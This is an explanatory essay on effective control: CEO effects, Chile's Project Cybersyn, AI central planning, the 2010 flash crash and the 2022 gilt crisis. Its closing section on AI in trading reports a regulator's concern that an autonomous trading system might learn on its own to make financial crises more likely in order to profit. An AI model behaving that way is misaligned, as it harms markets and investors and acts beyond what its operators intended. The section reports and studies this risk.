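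Quigley and Graffin objected to subtracting the random figure from the real one. All of the variation in the random data is luck, but year, industry, firm and head together account for more than half of the variation in the real data, so less luck is left to be mistaken for the effect of heads. Adjusted R-squared, a standard correction for the number of categories, cut the effect of heads from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data and to zero in the random data. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how widely heads differ instead of adding up their individual averages, and got 21.8% for the real profits and 0.1% for the random ones.

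This is a good answer to luck that changes every year, but some luck lasts longer. A new head may inherit a successful product from a predecessor, or a disaster, as Mary Barra did when she took over General Motors shortly before it recalled cars with faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin concede that they have not dealt with luck that coincides with a tenure, but suggest that it probably cancels out, because it makes some heads look worse than they are and others look better. But it would not cancel out in a measure of variance, because luck that is unrelated to talent makes records more spread out and so inflates the measured effect of heads on average.

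If half of each year's luck in the imaginary firms carried over into the next year, the 800 powerless heads would appear to account for about 30% of the variation left after removing firm averages, instead of 15%. Neither of Quigley and Graffin's corrections would remove this excess, because both treat each year's luck as independent. Fitza's reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?* (2017), similarly argues that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of heads is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method one uses.

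### Executives who change firms

Luck at one company should not follow an executive to the next, so executives who change firms help separate their own influence from luck. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked about 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms. A model that predicted each firm's return on assets from its size, the year and its own average accounted for 72% of the variance, after adjustment for the number of categories. Adding who the chief executive was raised the figure to 74%, and adding finance chiefs and other top managers raised it to 77%.

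Managers differed noticeably in their results, even though these increases look tiny. Return on assets was about three percentage points higher than expected under a manager at the 75th percentile, and about three points lower under one at the 25th.

Bertrand and Schoar then checked whether managers who did well at one firm also did well at the next. For each extra point of return at a manager's first firm, the second firm earned 0.31 points more than expected while the manager was there. In the three years before the manager arrived, the figure was only 0.02, so managers with better records had not simply moved to firms that were already doing better.

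Managers' habits carried over from one firm to another much more than their results did. The corresponding figure was 0.80 for the share of earnings paid out in dividends, 0.74 for cash holdings and 0.65 for research spending. Top managers seem to have considerable effective control over what their firms do, but much less over how profitable it turns out to be. A chief executive can order a higher dividend, whereas profits also depend on customers and rivals.

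Because boards don't hire at random, Bertrand and Schoar do not claim that managers caused these differences. A board that has already decided to buy other companies may look for someone known for takeovers and wait for that person to arrive before starting.

### When a leader dies

An unexpected death is closer to an experiment, since nobody chooses its timing to suit the economy. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) identified 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compared economic growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. They left out assassinations because a country's troubles may prompt them.

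Growth did not rise or fall on average after a leader's death, which makes sense if good leaders die as often as bad ones. But it changed by more than usual, with the variance of the changes 31% higher than normal fluctuations would produce. From this, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth per year. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year.

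The effect came from autocrats, for whom the estimate was 2.1 points, and was strongest where there were no political parties. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, but there were few such deaths, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Leaders seem to matter most where institutions do little to restrain them. Similarly, according to Hambrick and Quigley, company heads have a much greater effect in the United States than in Japan, where law and custom leave them less discretion.

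Most studies of the deaths of company heads have measured something other than the heads' control over their firms' results. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), for example, studied how share prices reacted when American chief executives died unexpectedly between 1950 and 2009. Those reactions reflect what investors thought the executives were worth, and investors could be mistaken.

### Why people credit the person at the top

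In 1985, the psychologist James Meindl and two colleagues proposed that people often overrate leadership because it makes complicated events easier to understand. They called this the "romance of leadership". In their experiments, participants who read about a very good or very bad result held the leader more responsible than those who read about a moderate one. In 1987, Meindl and Sanford Ehrlich reported that people thought better of a company when they read that its results were due to its leaders.

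These experiments have not replicated well. Schyns and co-authors repeated one of the 1985 studies with a larger sample and did not get the original result. In a second study, people held leaders more responsible in normal times than in a crisis, contrary to the theory. *The romance of leadership* describes four attempts to reproduce the 1987 finding, none of which supported it. People may still overrate leaders, but there is little reason to think they do so in the ways Meindl described.

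Luck can look like skill even without any special bias, however. In the imaginary economy with random profits, a head has an even chance of beating the typical firm in any one year and a 1 in 32 chance of doing it five years running, so about 25 of the 800 heads would have a perfect record. By ordinary standards, each of them and the board that hired them would have good evidence that the head was in control. John Reed, who ran Citicorp, once said that success is "about the guy at the top" and dismissed capital, history and the bank's name as explanations.

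The growing belief in chief executives may be partly justified. Americans saw them as bland and interchangeable in the 1950s, but by the 1990s some were celebrities. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, found that heads accounted for 7.8% of the variance in return on assets in 1950–69 and 15.7% in 1990–2009. Unexplained variation also doubled, which would have increased the part of this share due to chance. But their multilevel model, which should remove luck that changes every year, also showed a rise, from 13.8% to 22.9%.

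### How much of a good record belongs to the head

These figures measure how much a firm's results depend on who runs it, which is narrower than effective control. If every candidate for the job would make the same decisions, the measured effect would be zero, even though any of them could quickly ruin the firm. A small CEO effect may therefore mean that company heads are powerless, that boards choose similar people, or that heads who act differently lose out to competitors.

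With that limit in mind, one can put rough numbers on the illusion. Suppose that a firm's return on assets is three points higher under its current head than its industry and history would predict, and that everyone, including the head, gives the head credit for all three. The best estimate of the head's real contribution is three points multiplied by the share of such differences that is not luck:

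| Basis for the estimate | Share that is real | Head's part of three points |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza: 3.9 of 17.7 | 22% | 0.7 |
| Bertrand and Schoar: what managers carry to a second firm | 31% | 0.9 |
| Quigley and Graffin: 13.0 of 18.0 | 72% | 2.2 |

Fitza's figure is probably too low because it subtracts too much for luck that changes every year, while Quigley and Graffin's is probably too high because it still includes luck that lasts. Bertrand and Schoar's avoids both problems, but it covers other top managers as well as chief executives and leaves out any skill that is useful at only one firm. The true effect is probably nearer one percentage point than three. Most of a head's apparent success would then be an illusion, but the remaining effect would still be large. The average firm in Quigley and Graffin's data earned 4.6% on its assets, so a head who really adds a point raises its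 profit by about a fifth.

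## Project Cybersyn: Chile's attempt to steer an economy by computer

By the end of 1971, Chile's government had nationalised more than 150 enterprises and was running twelve of the country's twenty largest companies. Salvador Allende, elected president in 1970, wanted to bring in socialism by legal means. He put the new state firms under a development agency called CORFO, which had never managed anything like them. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) describes how a small team then tried to build a computer system that would let the government manage so many firms.

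The government had too little control from the start. Workers often seized factories against President Allende's wishes, and less than a quarter of the firms taken over in his first year had been on the government's list. The government sent in managers called interventors, but it divided the posts equally among the coalition's parties regardless of how many competent people each could offer. According to Medina, workers in some factories refused to listen to interventors from other parties.

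In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to the management of firms. Beer arrived in November and explained his plan to President Allende in person, working up through a five-level hierarchy modelled on the human nervous system. When Beer reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, el pueblo" (the people).

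### The four parts

The first part of Project Cybersyn was a network of telex machines, which sent and received typed messages. The team found 400 of them in storage, bought by the previous government and never installed. The machines linked the factories to CORFO, and CORFO to the only mainframe the project could get time on. Beer's early reports described real-time control of the economy, but each firm could send its figures only once a day.

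Cyberstride, the second part, was software that checked those figures for signs of trouble. Engineers visited each factory and chose about five things to measure, such as output, energy use or the share of workers absent. They treated absence as a sign of "social unease". The program discarded figures within the normal range and tried to interpret the rest. If a mill that usually wove 1,000 metres of cloth a day reported 900, it might have had one bad day, dropped to a lower level or begun a long decline. A figure of 1,000 the next day would favour the first explanation, 900 the second and 800 the third, so the program revised its forecast as new figures came in.

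The third part, CHECO, was a simulator in which officials could try out economic policies before adopting them. It failed its first tests against national statistics, which Beer's team blamed on the statistics being old. CHECO never got past the experimental stage. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's later book on the subject, the statistician Cosma Shalizi found no mention of any decision-maker consulting CHECO.

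The last part was the operations room in Santiago, where officials would see the results and decide what to do.

### Beer's rule for passing problems upwards

Beer wanted problems such as broken looms to be solved without involving the president. Under his design, a warning from Cyberstride went first to the factory's interventor, who had a fixed time to solve the problem in whatever way he liked. If he failed, the warning went to the committee for his industry, then to CORFO's general managers, and only after that to senior officials in the operations room.

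The time allowed at each level determined how much freedom the level below had. If it was very short, the centre would have to deal with every breakdown, but if it was very long, a shortage of yarn could stop other factories before anyone who could move supplies heard of it. Beer called choosing these periods "designing freedom". The rule resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, except that the trigger for stepping in was time instead of cost.

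The staff did not follow the rule. When the software detected a problem, they told the factory, CORFO's telex room and the project's director at the same time, according to Shalizi's notes. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered sending results to CORFO without notifying the interventors at all. An interventor was therefore free to solve his own problems only if officials chose not to act on what they already knew.

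### What the room could do

The operations room looked like the bridge of a spaceship. Seven white fibreglass chairs faced inwards, with buttons on one armrest and an ashtray on the other, and screens covered most of the walls. The designers chose an odd number of chairs to prevent tied votes. They used large buttons instead of keyboards so that people who couldn't type could use the room and a man could thump a button to emphasise a point.

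The screens were not connected to a computer. Medina's *How to Manage a National Economy* explains that the buttons moved slides in projectors behind the wall, where an attendant looked after the machines and talked to the room by intercom. Graphic designers had drawn every chart by hand. The attendant posted warnings about factories by sticking strips of acrylic tape on the wall, each with the firm's name and an arrow pointing up or down.

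The information in the operations room was also less current than it appeared. Processing delays on the project's first mainframe exceeded 48 hours, so the team moved to a less busy machine. Even then, figures were held up by the wait for the daily telex, the computer run and the return of the results. Shalizi judges that these delays defeated Cyberstride's purpose of catching problems before they became serious, and gave overworked factory managers little reason to send in their figures promptly.

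Allende visited the operations room on 31 December 1972, when the summer heat had made the electronics malfunction. "You would push for one thing and something else would appear," one of the designers recalled. Medina writes that the room never became operational, so probably no economic decisions were made there.

Photographs of the room may have given people an exaggerated idea of the government's control. Beer urged the government to use Cybersyn in its propaganda, and Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the whole project "a masterful branding effort". The room is less likely to have fooled President Allende. After pressing the buttons, he reportedly told the team that it would be good to have the room working and that they should keep going.

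### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972, thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt and prepare the way for a coup. Flores set up an emergency centre and used the telex network to find out where fuel, raw materials and working trucks were, and which roads were open. About 2,000 messages a day came in from across the country. A CORFO official credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike.

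This was Cybersyn's one clear success, and it used almost none of the cybernetics. People read the messages and decided what to do. Shalizi notes that the main advantage over telephones was a written record, and that telegrams would have worked too.

Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure how much the system helped. The strike cut industrial output by about 9%. Edwards modelled twenty industrial sectors to estimate how much the loss of trucks should have hurt each one, then compared these estimates with what happened. The four sectors the government had prioritised did better than predicted, by 17 index points on average. About one in ten random picks of four sectors would have shown an equally large advantage over the rest, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

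The help was also uneven. It went mainly to sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and soldiers to help with distribution. Food and drink, where coordination was hardest, got no measurable benefit from having priority. The sectors that did well had the army's help as well as the telex network, so it is hard to say whether the army or the network made the difference.

The network helped the government make better use of the few vehicles whose drivers obeyed it. This was a real gain in effective control, but the network did not make the other drivers obey. The strike ended with a political settlement in which Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. When the truckers struck again in August 1973, the government again knew which roads were open but could not stop its opponents from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that used them.

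Flores and Beer drew opposite conclusions about Cybersyn from the first strike. Flores still thought it useful, but no longer believed that it could regulate problems as large as Chile's. Beer wanted to extend it from production to distribution and consumption. In *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her book, Medina connects Flores's doubts with his rise to higher office, where he saw that a coup was a real possibility. Beer, by contrast, visited Chile for about two weeks at a time.

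### What the coup cut short

The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and work on Cybersyn, then less than two years old, stopped soon afterwards. According to project notes, just over a quarter of the nationalised industries were on the system by May 1973, and more would probably have followed. Beer had begun to plan training for workers' committees and wanted workers to build the models of their own factories, since they knew the factories best, but nobody can say whether this would have worked. Days before the coup, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace, for reasons that remain unclear.

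With more time and money, the team could also have fixed some of the faults. A second computer would have shortened the delays, but an American financial blockade made imported equipment hard to get. By the 1980s the software would have run on a desktop machine.

Cybersyn also had weaknesses unrelated to the coup or the hardware. A factory's interventor could not solve runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding or the lack of foreign credit, however early the warning came, because these problems did not originate in any one factory. The staff had already bypassed the rule that protected the factories' independence. Cyberstride compared each factory only with its own past, so it could detect a fall in a mill's output but not work out whether scarce cotton should go to that mill or to another. Shalizi concludes that the finished system would have been an early version of what managers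 now call a dashboard and would not have replaced the market.

### Could a computer replace the market?

Other people did want computers to do the market's work. The argument over replacing the market began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that socialism could not allocate resources rationally, because without private owners there would be no real prices for machines and materials. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up.

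Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). Finding the right prices means solving a large set of simultaneous equations, and Lange wrote that a computer could now do this in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He accepted that some problems were still too large for computers, but thought computers were better than markets at planning investment many years ahead.

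A simpler set of equations, for quantities instead of prices, shows what a computer can and cannot do here. Suppose that making a tonne of coal uses up 0.1 tonnes of steel, that making a tonne of steel uses up 0.5 tonnes of coal, and that households and builders want 90 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. Then:

steel = 0.1 × coal + 90

coal = 0.5 × steel + 50

The answer is 100 tonnes of each. A computer can solve the same problem for thousands of goods.

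Hayek's objection, made in 1945 in answer to Lange's earlier proposal, is about where the planner's numbers come from. If a furnace manager discovers how to make steel with 0.4 tonnes of coal instead of 0.5, the economy needs only about 90 tonnes of coal, and a planner who hasn't heard of the discovery will order about ten too many. In a market, the manager buys less coal. A faster computer wouldn't correct the planner's error, because it would still use the old figure.

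The Soviet Union had a more basic problem getting economic data. From 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, promoted a national computer network, later called OGAS, that would connect factories to regional centres and to Moscow. Slava Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) describes how the plan failed. Ministries and the statistical agency did not want to give up control of their information, and the finance minister opposed the plan when it reached the Politburo in 1970. The leadership approved a much weaker version, and ministries went on building separate systems that often could not exchange data. Soviet leaders had formal authority over nearly the whole economy but could not make their own ministries share the figures needed to plan it.

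### Planning with AI

AI has revived the dispute because it can use much more information than Lange's computers could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens two obstacles to central control by turning some of what local managers know into data that can be shared, and by letting headquarters consider far more of that data at once.

In their model, a headquarters deals with N identical managers, each with one asset, such as a shop. It can take in information about only K of the assets. Running the assets together makes a manager's extra effort λ times as productive, while a manager working without headquarters gets only a share α of the usual benefit from that effort. Once local knowledge can travel, central ownership is certain to produce more if

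λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten shops and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of five shops needs λ above about 2.5 to justify taking decisions away from the shops. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, a λ of 1.24 is enough, so modest gains from coordination would justify the change.

Some firms did this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. But the company still bought its flour at market prices, and customers who disliked its biscuits could go elsewhere. Such examples are good evidence that software can centralise a firm, but much weaker evidence that it could run an economy without markets.

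Zou (2025) argues in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that people often discover what they know by acting, as when an entrepreneur risks money on a product and finds out whether anyone wants it, so there may be no data for an AI to collect beforehand. Zou also argues that people have reason to distort their figures if they expect a planner to use them. A planner could answer the first objection in part by running experiments, as Lange's board would have done with prices. The second is harder to answer with better technology, since factory managers who want an easier target can also use AI to justify it.

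Simulations have not settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a simulated planner with a simulated market in economies of 150 sectors. On a combined measure of unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other failings, where lower is better, the planner scored 0.11 and the market 0.31 in the final tests. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The planner is given the amount of each good that every sector needs to make the others, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no planner could have. In a typical run, about 40% of the market's sectors had no firms.

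Even a planning system that worked would not necessarily put people in control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move decisions from local managers to headquarters, and warn that political power may become more concentrated too. But if software worked out a plan from millions of figures, an official at headquarters could not easily tell how changing one line would affect the rest, and might sign the plan for the same reason the wholesaler's manager signs her orders.

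## Financial markets: the crash of May 2010 and the British bond crisis of 2022

Cybersyn's factories reported once a day. By 2010, programs on the Chicago futures exchange could place and cancel an order within thousandths of a second. People owned these programs, wrote their rules and could switch them off. On 6 May that year, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, with no news to explain either movement. The British bond crisis of 2022 lasted weeks, so people had time to respond. The government dropped its tax plan, and the prime minister resigned.

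### A program with one rule

The official account of the 2010 crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares.

Shares had been falling all day, partly because of fears about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The firm's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or the speed of the sale.

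This rule uses heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If trading firms then resell those contracts to one another and the volume doubles to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyers have appeared.

According to the joint report, the first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade extremely fast and seldom hold anything for long. By 2:41 they were selling as well. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:28 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The report compares this to a game of hot potato. By then, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

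At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the exchange had programmed this pause to prevent chains of automatic sell orders from moving the price by more than six index points, or about half a per cent. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its earlier level.

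### What people did during the crash

Nobody could have followed the trading in those last 14 seconds. But Waddell & Reed's program had been selling for about 13 minutes by then, long enough for somebody at the firm to notice the falling price and stop the program. It kept selling as the price recovered. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that regulators found one firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51.

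In the market for individual shares, people stepped in, and this made the crash worse. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop after an extreme price movement so that staff could assess the situation. When the programs stopped, the staff could not tell whether terrible news, faulty data or someone else's mistake had moved prices. According to the joint report, some firms offered worse prices and many withdrew altogether. Others traded by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could follow only some of their usual shares.

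Each firm had good reason to be cautious, but together they removed most of the buyers. Sell orders then matched with "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes.

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Someone who had sold at a 50% loss got nothing back. Many of the victims were small investors who had left standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the crash, so nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would be cancelled. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, called for fixed standards for cancelling trades.

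### The dispute over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts. They identified 16 high-frequency traders from their behaviour over the previous three days and found that this behaviour did not change during the crash. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further.

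This finding partly clears the high-frequency traders of blame, since they did not suddenly change how they traded. However, trading habits that are harmless on a normal day can still do harm when a huge seller arrives. The finding also means that a crash can happen without any program malfunctioning.

In April 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. Sarao had practised "spoofing", which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted that on the day of the crash his software kept several very large sell orders a few price steps above the market. The software changed them more than 81,000 times so that almost none would go through.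 These orders made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders on display.

Sarao cancelled those orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. The orders might already have scared off buyers, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found almost no connection between orders so far from the current price and later price changes. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and found that Waddell & Reed's order in an already nervous market was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some trading programs reacted to distant orders, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

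Sarao's admissions do not settle the question, since he made them to resolve charges that carried up to 380 years in prison. He also admitted only that he had manipulated the price and contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, not that he had caused the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after Sarao had helped the government identify other cheats.

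There is less agreement about why the fall stopped. CME Group credits its five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were arriving later and later, so some traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. The pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

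On any of these accounts, nobody intended the crash. Sarao wanted small price movements he could profit from, and Waddell & Reed wanted protection from falling prices. The firm probably had the most effective control at 2:32, when it chose the program's settings. In an earlier sale, it had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The market was calmer then, so the comparison is imperfect, but a slower program or one with a minimum price would probably have done much less damage.

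### Setting limits in advance

After the crash, regulators set limits that would work without anyone having to react in time. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% or more within five minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved a stricter system called "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share.

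A separate rule, the circuit breaker, stops trading across the whole stock market after a large fall. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* explains that the version in force since 1988 was not triggered in 2010 because its first threshold was a fall of 10%. The new thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes if they are reached before 3:25 p.m., and the third stops it for the rest of the day. The 7% threshold would have been triggered in May 2010. It stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

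Regulators can misjudge these limits. On 24 August 2015, the limits on single securities triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many in funds that hold a collection of shares. Traders could not easily work out what a fund was worth while trading was paused in the shares it held or in similar funds. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, and the regulator then abandoned it.

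China's regulators could not make investors hold on to their shares, but they could withdraw a bad rule within a week. Under the American limits, regulators had little to do on the day itself but much more influence over how far prices could move before trading stopped.

### How borrowing forced British pension funds to sell

The British crisis began with pension schemes that had promised their members fixed incomes for life. To make sure they could pay, the schemes bought gilts, which are bonds issued by the British government. A gilt's price falls when its yield, the annual return a buyer earns at that price, goes up. The fall is large for payments far in the future. A payment of £100 due in 30 years is worth about £31 today at a yield of 4%, but only £23 at 5%.

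Rising yields also reduce the present cost of the pensions that a scheme has promised, so many schemes were becoming better off on paper. But they had borrowed to buy more gilts, often through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. As soon as gilt prices fell, lenders wanted more collateral, in cash or gilts, within days, while the benefit from cheaper pensions would arrive over decades.

Suppose that a fund has £100 of its own money and borrows £200 to buy £300 of gilts, so that its gilts are worth three times its own money. Gilt prices then fall by 20%:

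| | Gilts | Debt | Own money | Gilts ÷ own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £300 | £200 | £100 | 3 |
| After prices fall by 20% | £240 | £200 | £40 | 6 |
| After the fund sells £120 of gilts | £120 | £80 | £40 | 3 |

To restore the original ratio, the fund has to sell half of its remaining gilts and use the money to repay debt. In general:

forced sales = original value of gilts × fractional fall in price × (original ratio − 1)

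In this example, the fund must sell £300 × 0.2 × 2 = £120 of gilts. If many funds sell at once and push the price down by another 5%, each must sell a further £12 of gilts, which may lower the price again. A fund that starts with a ratio of three loses all of its own money when prices fall by a third.

The pension schemes could have avoided the sales by adding cash. In the example, using £40 of new money to repay debt would restore the ratio without the fund selling anything. But many smaller schemes shared pooled funds, and getting money from all of them took longer than the lenders would wait, so selling assets worth three times as much as the cash needed was often the quickest option.

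### From the tax plan to the resignation

On 23 September 2022, 17 days after Liz Truss became prime minister, her finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion of tax cuts and a large increase in borrowing, without publishing an independent forecast of their effect on public finances. Professional Pensions' *Bank of England says lessons must be learned from LDI crisis* reports that the pound fell by about 4% against the dollar that day, and that managers of liability-driven investment (LDI) funds began to warn the Bank of England, Britain's central bank. The yield on 30-year British government bonds (gilts) rose from about 3.8% before the announcement to about 5% on the morning of 28 September.

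The Bank's deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe, described what happened next in a letter to members of parliament (Cunliffe, 2022). On the evening of 27 September, fund managers told the Bank that several LDI funds were about to owe more than they owned. Their lenders would probably have seized the funds' gilts and sold them. The Bank thought that at least £50 billion of long-term gilts might be put up for sale within a short time, in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day. Its officials worked through the night on a plan with the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry.

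The next day the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point on the day of the announcement. On 10 October the Bank raised the daily limit, and it soon added gilts whose payments rise with inflation. In total it bought £19.3 billion, less than a third of the £65 billion its original offer allowed. By mid-January 2023 it had sold them all at a profit.

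People disagreed about how close the system had come to disaster. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that several industry experts rejected talk of widespread pension fund collapses, and that the Pensions Regulator thought most schemes had sensible plans for meeting their lenders' demands. Both sides could be right, because a scheme can survive the failure of an LDI fund it has invested in even if the resulting sales cause chaos in the gilt market. Cunliffe also confirmed that the Bank had not run stress tests on these funds, so it too knew less about the danger than it needed to.

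The government abandoned most of the tax plan despite the Bank's purchases. On 3 October it dropped its proposal to abolish the highest rate of income tax. On 14 October Truss dismissed Kwarteng and gave up a large tax cut for companies. Three days later the new finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, reversed nearly everything that remained. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

### Did markets overrule the government?

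On one reading, investors stopped an elected government from carrying out its policy. The government had formal authority to propose its taxes and a large majority in parliament to pass them. But it planned to sell about £194 billion of gilts that financial year, and nobody had to buy them at a price the government liked. Investors could make borrowing more expensive without acting together or even having a view on tax policy. Each needed only to decide what price was worth paying, like Hayek's tin buyers.

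When the Bank announced its purchases on 28 September, the yield dropped by over a point, although the tax plan had not changed. Much of the preceding rise must therefore have come from forced selling and the fear of more of it, rather than from investors' opinions of the plan. A fund that sold because its lender demanded money had the same effect on the price as an investor who sold because he thought Truss's policy would cause inflation, but only the investor was judging the government.

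Several of the government's own members of parliament also stood in the way. They had said they would not support abolishing the top tax rate, and they eventually made Truss's position impossible. These members were responding to voters as well as to the bond market. The average rate on a new two-year fixed mortgage rose from 4.7% to more than 6% in less than two weeks, and support for the government collapsed in the polls.

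The other reading is that one public body kept control while another lost it. The Bank could create as many pounds as it needed to buy gilts, so it could not run out of money. Its announcement changed the price within hours, and it spent far less than it had offered to. This is strong evidence of effective control, because little else about the market changed.

But the Bank had less freedom to act than that suggests. Inflation was close to 10%, and the Bank had been about to start selling some of its large holdings of gilts to help bring inflation down. If it had kept buying for months, investors might have concluded that it was financing the government and had given up on inflation, so it needed an end date. On 11 October its governor, Andrew Bailey, told the funds that they had three days left. The deadline also put pressure on the government, since nobody knew what yields would do once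 the Bank stopped buying. By 12 October the 30-year yield was back at about 5%.

The second reading explains the rescue of the gilt market better than the first. It explains the tax plan less well, because the Bank had no authority over taxes and could not make the plan popular with lenders, voters or members of parliament. The government might have kept more of its plan if pension funds had borrowed less, or if it had published a forecast or made smaller tax cuts. It had real choices on 22 September, but they became much more expensive a week later.

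Ministers seem to have overestimated their control. On 25 September, two days after the plan shook the markets, Kwarteng said in a television interview that there were more tax cuts to come. In a newspaper essay in February 2023, Truss wrote that nobody at the Treasury had warned ministers about LDI funds while the plan was being prepared. Truss had a reason to share the blame, but Kwarteng spoke before the outcome was known. Such confidence is not unusual, though the traders who pressed keys that had no effect differed widely in how much influence they thought they had.

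As in 2010, the authorities responded by setting new limits. In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. Such a rise would roughly halve the value of a payment due in 30 years. It would therefore wipe out a fund that held only gilts of that kind, if they were worth at least twice the fund's own money. Funds now have to hold more of their own money or keep more cash within reach, but they are less likely to have to sell at the worst moment.

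### AI in trading

The programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written, and British pension funds ended up selling together without sophisticated software. Regulators worry that AI could make both problems worse. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and then sell at the same time. It also raised the possibility that a highly autonomous trading system could learn that it makes more money in a crisis and, without being instructed to, act to make one more likely. Waddell & Reed's program likewise sold faster when other firms passed contracts among themselves, although nobody had instructed it to do so.

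There is little direct evidence about either danger. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested the first in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They had language models repeat earlier experiments in which human participants received a private clue about an asset's value, saw what previous traders had done, and decided whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their own clue than people had, and followed the crowd less. But when the researchers explicitly guided the models towards maximising profit, they could get the models to follow the crowd when this was profitable.

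These results are mildly reassuring about panics in which people copy one another. They are less relevant to a repeat of 2022, when funds sold together because they had made the same bet with borrowed money and faced the same demands from lenders. In the example above, a fund run by an AI system that never copied anyone would still have to sell £120 of gilts.

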